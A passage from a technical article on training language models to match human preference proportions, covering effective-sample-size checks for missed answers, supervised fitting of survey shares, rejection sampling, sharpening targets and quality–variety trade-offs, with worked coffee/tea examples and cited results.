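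An estimate of the partition function $Z$ from these responses is also too low, as in the DPG example with no tea in the sample. If the missing answer has a score of 20 and the only other answer has a score of 80, the estimate is about 80 instead of 100. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves that, in general, if a policy never gives some answers, the estimate of $Z$ from its samples is too low on average by those answers' share of $Z$. However, this shortfall can't be detected from the sample without an independent estimate of $Z$.

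Effective sample size, a common check on weighted samples, can make the problem look even less serious. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size estimates how many direct samples from the target would be as informative as the $N$ weighted ones. If all the weights are equal, it is $N$. If one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares this to a poll that is unreliable because a few votes count as thousands.

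In the example, 256 responses that all miss the rare answer have equal weights and therefore the maximum effective sample size, 256. If one response contains the rare answer, its weight is $20/0.001 = 20{,}000$, and the effective sample size falls to about 4. The check therefore detects the problem only when the sample happens to include the neglected answer. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula depends only on the weights and can't detect a lack of variety in the samples.

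Using a target with eight separate clusters of points, Xu showed that a sampler can have a high effective sample size while missing most of the target. A sampler that reproduced only one cluster had an effective sample size of 99% of the maximum but missed 87% of the target. Trained samplers that reached two clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the maximum and missed 78% to 87% of the target.

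Effective sample size is better at detecting wrong proportions among answers that the policy still gives. If the target is 51/49 and the policy is 99/1, the effective size of a large sample is only about 4% of its actual size. Comparing the estimate of $Z$ with a trusted value is better at detecting lost answers, but the estimate is correct on average for any policy that still gives every answer, however skewed its proportions. Neither check works well on the full text of long responses, because length alone can make the weights differ by factors of millions.

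### Using samples from elsewhere

*Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a comparison of sampling methods, concludes that measures averaged over a model's own samples are less sensitive to missing answers than measures that use samples from the target. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes the same distinction for effective sample size, which has a second version based on target samples:

$$\text{ESS}_{\text{forward}} = \frac{N}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{p(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)}}, \qquad y_i \sim p.$$

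In the example with the 20% answer, the ratio $p/\pi$ is 200 for the neglected answer and 0.8 for the common one. About ten of 50 target samples contain the neglected answer, so the average ratio is about 41 and the effective sample size is about 2.5% of $N$. The chance that all 50 miss the answer is about 1 in 70,000, so 50 target samples are far more informative here than 256 samples from the policy.

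Survey respondents' answers are samples from the target, and a developer can compute the policy's probability for each one. For a target defined by a formula, *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) describes how to draw approximate samples by accepting or rejecting another model's responses, and how to estimate how far the result is from the target. Other models, human-written lists and prompts that ask for unusual answers can also supply answers to check. All of these sources could still miss the same answer. Xu proves that no finite number of checks on a target's scores can rule out missing probability elsewhere, so a clean result means only that the search found nothing.

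### Three measures that can improve while the match gets worse

Entropy, lexical diversity (how much the wording varies) and pass@k don't depend on the target proportions, so all three can improve while the match gets worse.

Suppose 90% of people prefer coffee and 10% prefer tea. Before training, the policy recommends coffee 88% of the time and tea 12%, with one fixed sentence for each. After training, it recommends each drink half the time, with five equally likely wordings for each. For pass@10, an attempt counts as successful if it recommends tea.

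| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over complete responses | 0.37 | 2.30 |
| Different responses in a large sample | 2 | 10 |
| Pass@10 for tea | 72% | 99.9% |
| Total variation from the 90/10 target | 2 points | 40 points |

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes entropy more informative by comparing it with log loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to real text. If the two differ, the model is more or less certain than it should be. But they can be equal even when the model's proportions don't match people's preferences. For example, a policy that gives two answers equal probability has an entropy and a log loss of 0.69 whether people split 50/50 or 90/10.

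Baldelli and colleagues found a similar conflict in a real model, though they used different prompts for each measure. After they fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B on random-number tasks, the share of distinct answers to requests such as "name a random city" rose from 6% to 40%. But when they asked it to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over the four positions, the total variation distance from an even spread rose from 0.28 to 0.32.

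### Three gaps between people's choices and the output

Even a careful measurement of the policy may not describe what users receive, because the sampling settings can change the policy's probabilities. The output can also fail to match people's preferences because the reward model misjudges their choices or because the policy misses the target that the reward model defines.

| Stage | Coffee/tea | Error added |
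|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 60/40 | |
| Softmax of the reward model's scores | 65/35 | 5 points |
| Trained policy at temperature 1 | 75/25 | 10 points |
| Output at temperature 0.5 | 90/10 | 15 points |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns odds of 3 to 1 for coffee over tea into 9 to 1. Nucleus sampling can distort the proportions even more. If it keeps only the top 70% of the probability, tea never appears because coffee alone reaches that threshold.

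The total error is 30 points, the sum of the three errors. With total variation, the total can never exceed the sum, but it can be smaller if errors in opposite directions cancel. Each error therefore needs its own measurement. The developer can compare the reward model's shares with survey results before training the policy, and then compare the policy's shares at temperature 1 with the reward model's. Xiao and colleagues' preference-matching divergence covers only this second gap. To measure the third error, the developer can sample the same policy again with the settings that users will get.

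Changing the temperature can also partly correct a policy that is too concentrated, but the correction is limited because it never changes which answer is most common. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on political survey questions. The original model's average Wasserstein distance from the human shares was 0.22. The best single temperature reduced it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question, using the human answers, reduced it to 0.11. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions without using the human answers to those questions.

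### Supervised training on known proportions

If a developer already knows the proportions, training the model directly on the target distribution with cross-entropy is simpler than using a reward. Minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, which is also DPG's objective. Unlike DPG, supervised training doesn't rely on the policy to produce the rare answers, and it needs no reward model or partition function.

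The developer can train the model on the target shares directly or on individual answers drawn in those proportions, such as 51 that suggest coffee and 49 that suggest tea. The average update is the same. Baldelli and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 models, using prompts that ask for a random number from a stated distribution. Both methods reduced the Wasserstein error by a median factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. Their results were statistically indistinguishable when the number of updates was the same, though in the main experiments training on individual answers used about ten times as many updates.

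Suh and colleagues applied the method to public opinion, fine-tuning four models on 3,229 Pew Research Center survey questions to match the answer shares of 22 groups of Americans. Each prompt named the group. On questions about new topics, the average distance between the model's shares and the group's was 0.094 to 0.106, compared with 0.138 to 0.173 for the best prompting method on each model. On a survey from a different organization, it was 0.096 to 0.121. These are large improvements, but the errors are still about three times the 0.03 expected from resampling people. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one of the models to 0.07.

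In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on individual answers instead of shares. The data came from more than 40 sources and included survey responses, ratings and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. They tested the models on seven new datasets, most of them about human responses.

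The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned versions also gave 0.069, so the result did not depend on starting with a pretrained model. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained models in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. The divergence covers only valid answers, so it does not reflect the increase in their total probability, from about half in the pretrained models to over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

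### Supervised training compared with rewards

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, compared supervised training with two kinds of reward. They gave Qwen3-4B a profile of a survey respondent and asked it to answer as that person. The first reward was 1 for matching the person's actual answer and 0 otherwise. The second added a term for proportions, which was the share of a demographic group who chose the answer minus a running estimate of how often the model gave it for members of that group.

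The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares, averaged over questions and groups. The last column shows the correlation between each group's difference from the overall result in the model's answers and the same difference in people's answers. The bottom row is an artificial baseline that ignores the profile and samples every answer from the overall human shares.

| Method | Divergence, training questions | Divergence, new questions | Accuracy, training questions (%) | Group correlation, training questions |
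|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.169 | 0.120 | 39.9 | 0.22 |
| Supervised training | 0.0075 | 0.031 | 47.2 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy reward | 0.104 | 0.103 | 51.6 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy and proportion reward | 0.068 | 0.088 | 52.4 | 0.33 |
| Overall shares for everyone | 0.0071 | 0.0062 | 46.4 | 0.00 |

For two answers, a divergence of 0.0075 corresponds to turning an even split into 62/38, 0.068 to 84/16, and 0.104 to 90/10. Supervised training came much closer to the human shares than either reward did, even on new questions. Its lower accuracy is expected, since a policy that samples in proportion has to give minority answers some of the time. If people with the same profile split 60/40, always giving the majority answer is right 60% of the time, while sampling at 60/40 is right 52%.

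The low group correlation is a more serious problem, but it probably comes from how Ma and colleagues set up the training. Each prompt contained a person's full profile, while the target was the answer distribution of one of that person's groups, chosen at random. If 80% of Republicans agree with a statement and a Republican's 12 other groups, including the whole sample, are each split 50/50, the average target for that profile is only about 52%. Sampling noise can easily hide such a small difference. Suh and colleagues named one group per prompt and trained on that group's answer distribution, and their model did reproduce the pattern of disagreement between education levels.

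The proportion reward was also at a disadvantage, because the accuracy term pulls the optimum away from the human shares. If people split 60/40 between two unordered answers and the profile doesn't help predict which one a person chose, the two terms balance at 70/30. GRPO's standardization weakens the proportion term further. With two answers, standardization preserves only which answer had the higher reward, and the accuracy term determines that unless the model's share is off by more than 50 points. The proportion term can therefore have little effect except on questions with three or more answers.

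Ma and colleagues caution that supervised training also differed in its starting point, prompt and training schedule, and that its model answered without reasoning first. The experiment is good evidence that fitting known shares directly works better than adding a proportion term to an accuracy reward. It is weaker evidence about trajectory balance or DPG, because their optimum would be the human shares if the developer used those shares as the target.

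Supervised training has mostly succeeded on questions with a short list of answer options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* also trained its model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people open-ended questions, such as to name something people read besides books. To test the model, the researcher generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups' probabilities with the human shares. Total variation on new questions fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The share of new questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from 30% to 20%. Total variation was 0.60 even on the training questions, so the mismatch was not only due to the questions being new.

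## Limiting the loss of output quality

A model that samples answers exactly in proportion to people's preferences still gives many users an answer they don't want. Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users. A proportional model gives A to 60% of the users who want A and B to 40% of the users who want B, so it satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%.

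### When proportional sampling serves users

With two answers, the loss is $q(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the minority's share. It is 1 percentage point for a 51/49 split and 8 points for 60/40, and it reaches its maximum of 12.5 points for 75/25. The loss can be larger with many answers. If half of users want A and the rest want hundreds of different things, always giving A satisfies 50% of users, while proportional sampling satisfies about 25%.

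Once users see several responses, the 60/40 policy satisfies more of them than the policy that always gives A. With three independent samples, someone who wants A sees it with probability $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, and someone who wants B sees it with probability $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$. Overall, this satisfies about 88% of users, while always giving A still satisfies 60%. With two samples, 60/40 is the best split and satisfies 76%. With three, the best split is 55/45, but it satisfies less than half a percentage point more users than 60/40. An interface that can tell the two answers apart could do better still by showing one of each.

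Proportional sampling therefore suits users who ask for several suggestions, and researchers who want the responses as a group to resemble a population. It is a poor way to choose a single answer for one person, especially if the conversation contains clues about what that person wants. If the clues point to the right answer 80% of the time, following them satisfies 80% of users, more than proportional sampling or always giving A. But always giving A may be unfair, because it fails the same 40% of people every time. To avoid that on a political question, a developer might accept an 8-point drop in the share of users satisfied.

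### Separating taste from error

These calculations assume that both answers are legitimate. If the minority answer is a mistake, matching its share helps nobody. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when labelers have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

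Preference datasets contain both real differences in preference and careless ratings. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, and suggests that much of the disagreement is random. The rate would be about the same if raters split 75/25 on every pair of responses. A model that matched these proportions would partly reproduce the raters' carelessness.

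The percentages alone don't show whether labelers disagree because of error or taste. Many statistical models of labeler competence treat the consensus as correct, and *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that this risks discarding valid disagreement by minorities. Its method instead looks for systematic differences between groups. Suppose labelers split 70/30 overall. If one group splits 90/10 and another of equal size splits 50/50, random error is unlikely to explain the difference. If both groups split 70/30, the cause could be error or a taste unrelated to group membership. Asking the same people again would help, because careless mistakes tend to change and tastes tend to persist. Misconceptions also persist, and whole groups can share them, so factual questions need an outside check as well.

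A developer can also sort the training prompts by type. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines eight categories according to what should vary between responses. The table combines some of them and adds a target that would suit each.

| Prompt | What should vary | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Nothing of substance | The correct answer every time |
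| Several correct answers, or a random choice | Which answer appears | A rule, such as equal shares |
| A problem with one solution | The method | The correct solution by a mix of methods |
| An encyclopedia-style question | The factual perspective | Accurate responses only, with a mix of perspectives |
| Creative writing, advice or opinion | The creative elements or the viewpoint | People's preferences |

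The developer would train with a matching objective on the last row and with ordinary reward maximization on the first. A factual prompt misplaced in the matching set teaches the model to repeat labelers' mistakes, and the model loses the minority answer to a question of taste if that question is in the reward-maximization set. If 15% of factual prompts were in the matching set and labelers erred on 10% of those, the model would answer about 1.5% of factual prompts wrongly as a result. That error rate may be tolerable for trivia but not for drug doses, so the developer should require more evidence before putting a prompt in the matching set when a wrong answer could do more harm.

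Models' sorting is itself unreliable. Jain and colleagues found that commercial models chose the right category about 85% of the time and open models about 50%. Some errors, such as confusing creative writing with advice, would do little harm here. When asked for diversity in general terms, models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with one correct answer. Telling them what kind of variation suited the task kept GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet to a single answer. In preliminary training experiments, a task-specific diversity reward also increased variety on open-ended prompts and could suppress it where only one answer was right.

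### Sharpening the target

A developer can recover some of the lost satisfaction by raising the target shares to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring a 60/40 split gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69/31.

| Power | Share of A/B (%) | Satisfied by one response (%) | Satisfied by at least one of three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 52 | 88 |
| 2 | 69/31 | 54 | 85 |
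| 5 | 88/12 | 58 | 72 |
| 10 | 98/2 | 60 | 62 |
| Always A | 100/0 | 60 | 60 |

Each percentage point moved from B to A raises satisfaction with a single response by the same 0.2 points, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer any particular compromise. Sharpening makes more sense as a correction for noise. If labelers choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing reduces that answer's share to 6%. But it also reduces a legitimate 20% minority preference to 6%, so the power should depend on the prompt.

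Slocum and colleagues built sharpening into training. Their method, soft preference learning, splits the usual KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ and a penalty with weight $\beta$ for responses that the reference model considers unlikely. The optimal policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\left(r(y)/\alpha\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives standard training. At $\alpha = 1$, the preference shares are raised to the power of 1. The researchers call this proportional representation, but the reference model still has some influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used, a reference model that favors A by 9 to 1 would turn a 60/40 preference for A into 65/35.

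The best results came from settings between these two. The sample stories used $\alpha = 0.2$, which raises preferences to the fifth power and turns a 60/40 split into a target of about 88/12, before any influence from the reference model. Good quality at such settings is therefore not evidence that a proportional target would do as well.

### Temperature, filtering and mixed objectives

Lowering the temperature when the model is in use also sharpens the proportions, but one token at a time. If a single token decides the answer, a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the proportions. With longer answers, it can change which response is most common. Suppose a model writes "iced tea" 40% of the time, and "hot tea" and "hot coffee" 30% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that the first word is "hot" rises from 60% to 69%, so "iced tea" falls to 31% and the other two rise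 to 35% each.

Sharpening whole responses preserves their order, which is why Slocum and colleagues present it as better, but it can reverse the order of outcomes. If coffee's 60% is split equally among ten wordings and tea's 40% is all on one, squaring the probability of each response gives coffee 18% and tea 82%. A developer who wants to sharpen preferences should therefore sharpen the outcome shares and then divide each share among its wordings.

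Filtering, such as restricting the target to plausible text, removes bad responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The share of each answer can still change if responses giving one answer fail the filter more often. If 5% of responses giving A fail and 20% of those giving B do, a 60/40 split becomes 64/36. The developer could detect this by checking the failure rate for each answer, and compensate by raising B's share before filtering.

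The effect of adding a reward-maximizing term to the training objective depends on the matching loss. With the preference-matching entropy objective, a reward term of weight $\lambda$ is equivalent to a lower weight on entropy, and it sharpens the target with a power of $1+\lambda$. Forward KL, the loss behind supervised training on known shares, preserves more of the minority share when $\lambda$ is large. Both objectives turn 60/40 into about 69/31 at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 10$ the entropy objective leaves B with 1%, while forward KL leaves it with 8%. The theorem-proving experiments showed the same trade-off between precision and coverage, which was controlled by the choice of divergence.

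### Rejection sampling after training

Training usually stops short of its target, but a developer can correct the remaining error by discarding some of the model's responses. If $p$ is the target and $\pi$ the trained policy, the system draws a response $y$ and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{p(y)}{M\,\pi(y)}, \qquad \text{where } M \ge \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \text{ for every } y.$$

If the sampler rejects the response, it draws another. The chance of drawing and accepting a particular response is $\pi(y) \times p(y)/(M\pi(y)) = p(y)/M$, so accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly. The acceptance rate is $1/M$, so the sampler needs $M$ draws on average to accept a response.

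*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) works out the rule for two outcomes. Suppose the target is 60/40 but the policy gives A 75% of the time. The ratios of target to policy are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so $M = 1.6$. The system accepts every B response and half of the A responses, so it keeps an average of 37.5 A and 25 B responses out of every 100, a 60/40 split. It needs an average of 1.6 draws per answer. If the policy gave A 99% of the time, it would need an average of 40 draws.

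The method needs a scorer whenever the model is in use. For outcome shares, the scorer is a classifier that identifies each answer, and the developer also has to know the target shares and the policy's shares for the prompt. A simpler procedure, which doesn't need the policy's shares, is to choose an outcome at random according to the target and then draw responses until the model produces it. This takes 2.4 draws on average in the 75/25 example. If the target is a formula over complete responses, the reward model has to score every draw. Differences in length can also make $M$ impractically large.

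When the target is the KL-penalized distribution, drawing from the reference model avoids the ratio of text probabilities. The acceptance probability is then $\exp((r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is at least as high as any reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that acceptance becomes very rare when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the system would accept a response scoring one point below $r_{\max}$ only about once in every 22,000 times it drew one. This rule also reproduces the target's bias toward the reference model.

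If $M$ is unknown or too large, the developer can use a smaller cap and accept every response whose ratio exceeds it. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* introduced this method, called quasi-rejection sampling. With a cap of 10 instead of 40 in the 99/1 example, the expected number of draws falls to about 14, but the output is 86/14 instead of 60/40. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures the loss as the amount of target probability above the cap times the proposal's probability. Here that is $0.4 - 10 \times 0.01$, or 30 percentage points.

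### Exact constraints and approximate proportions

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* tested GUARD, which combines DPG training with a rejection step, on two filtered targets. In one task, Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in a 30-token text. In the other, a version of GPT-2 had to write a very positive ending to a story with a sad opening.

| Task | Acceptance rate before training | After training | Expected draws before | After |
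|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 | 2.4 |
| Positive ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 | 3.3 |

Training for the first task used 800,000 samples. It saves about 432 draws per accepted text, so the draws saved would match the samples used in training after roughly 1,850 accepted texts, ignoring the extra computation for updating the model.

Every output passes the filter, but the proportions among the outputs are those of the trained model. They would match the target exactly only if the draws came from the original model. Writing $\pi'$ for the distribution of accepted responses, the researchers prove that

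$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi') - \log(\text{acceptance rate}).$$

The last term is the part of the mismatch that rejection removes, and the first term on the right is the part that remains. For "amazing", the remaining divergence was 0.633. This was much lower than the 6.06 for a crude method that added the word to the end of any text lacking it, but it is still too large to guarantee accurate proportions. GUARD's texts were close in variety to samples from the exact target. When the researchers used prompting instead of training, "amazing" clustered near the beginning of the texts.

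Quasi-rejection sampling can reduce the remaining error, but it requires more draws. In a test with a less accurate trained model, halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as simple filtering, and reducing it by 90% took almost ten times as many. The researchers measured this divergence only from where "amazing" appeared in the text, which gives a lower bound on the full divergence.

Later work avoids the approximation when a program can check the constraint before the text is complete. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records every beginning that can't lead to a valid output and removes its probability from later draws. The valid outputs keep exactly the original model's relative probabilities, and the acceptance rate can only improve. When generating test programs, an older adaptive method still rejected over 99% of draws after 1,000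 samples, while the new method rejected between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, which means about 3 to 20 draws per valid program.

This method works well for grammar rules but not for judgments that depend on a whole response, such as whether an essay is persuasive. It also takes its proportions from the model it samples, so a developer would need to apply it to a model that already matches people's preferences.

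### Ratings of quality and variety

Comparing average ratings penalizes proportional sampling even when the writing is equally good. Suppose judges split 60/40 between answers A and B. One policy always gives A, while a proportional policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The proportional policy wins half the comparisons when it gives A and 40% when it gives B, so it wins 46% overall. A fairer test of writing quality would compare only responses that give the same answer.

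Most published comparisons test whether training can add variety without making responses worse. Slocum and colleagues compared soft preference learning with DPO on Mistral-7B, using three measures of quality and three of variety. One quality measure was GPT-4o-mini's judgment of answers to 500 difficult queries. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, soft preference learning had a better tradeoff than raising DPO's temperature. In six, it also beat methods that raise the temperature but exclude unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as variety increased, but soft preference learning rarely produced the kind of nonsensical text that DPO did at high temperatures.

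Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, soft preference learning beat standard DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%. So variety was most useful when the first answer was likely to be wrong and the system could check several answers.

Other evidence also suggests that raising the temperature has limited value. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, found that the quality of translations and summaries was fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it. They got a better tradeoff in most settings by joining the lower layers of a fine-tuned model to the upper layers of its base model, without further training. Excluding unlikely tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025)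 reanalyzed human ratings of min-p sampling, one such method, and found no overall advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

Training for quality and variety together can improve both. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports higher quality and more variety than the original model or GRPO, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In automatic ratings of stories, *CreativeInstruct* (2026) generally increased variety while keeping coherence, fluency and relevance competitive with those of standard instruction-tuned models.

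*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that base models usually produced more varied text than post-trained models when quality was ignored. When it counted only responses above a quality threshold, post-trained models could be the more varied ones.

Human ratings are rarer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) asked three people to rate sets of five stories from 1 to 5. The sets covered 30 prompts and three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two trained with earlier methods, DQO and DDPO, and one with their own method, DivLM. DivLM first trains the base model on fiction and restores 60% of the changes made by instruction tuning. It then uses GRPO to reward variety in genre, style, tone and names, but only in stories that meet a minimum quality standard. The automatic scores run from 0 to 1.

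| Model | Quality, people | Variety, people | Quality, automatic | Variety, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned | not rated | not rated | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| DQO | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| DDPO | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DivLM | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The human ratings are the stronger evidence because DivLM's training rewarded much of what the automatic scores measure. They show that stories can be more varied without being worse, but they don't cover the standard model. DDPO was rated low because few of its stories were complete (only 1.7% in the automatic test). The researchers suspect that people give poor stories less credit for being different, which would explain why DDPO scored much better for variety on the automatic measure than with human raters.

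DivLM's reward favors equal numbers of each genre, style and tone, whatever readers prefer. A developer could replace the equal numbers with readers' preferred shares. Training used ten stories per prompt, so those shares could only be multiples of 10%. A genre that 3% of readers wanted would have a target of either zero or one story.
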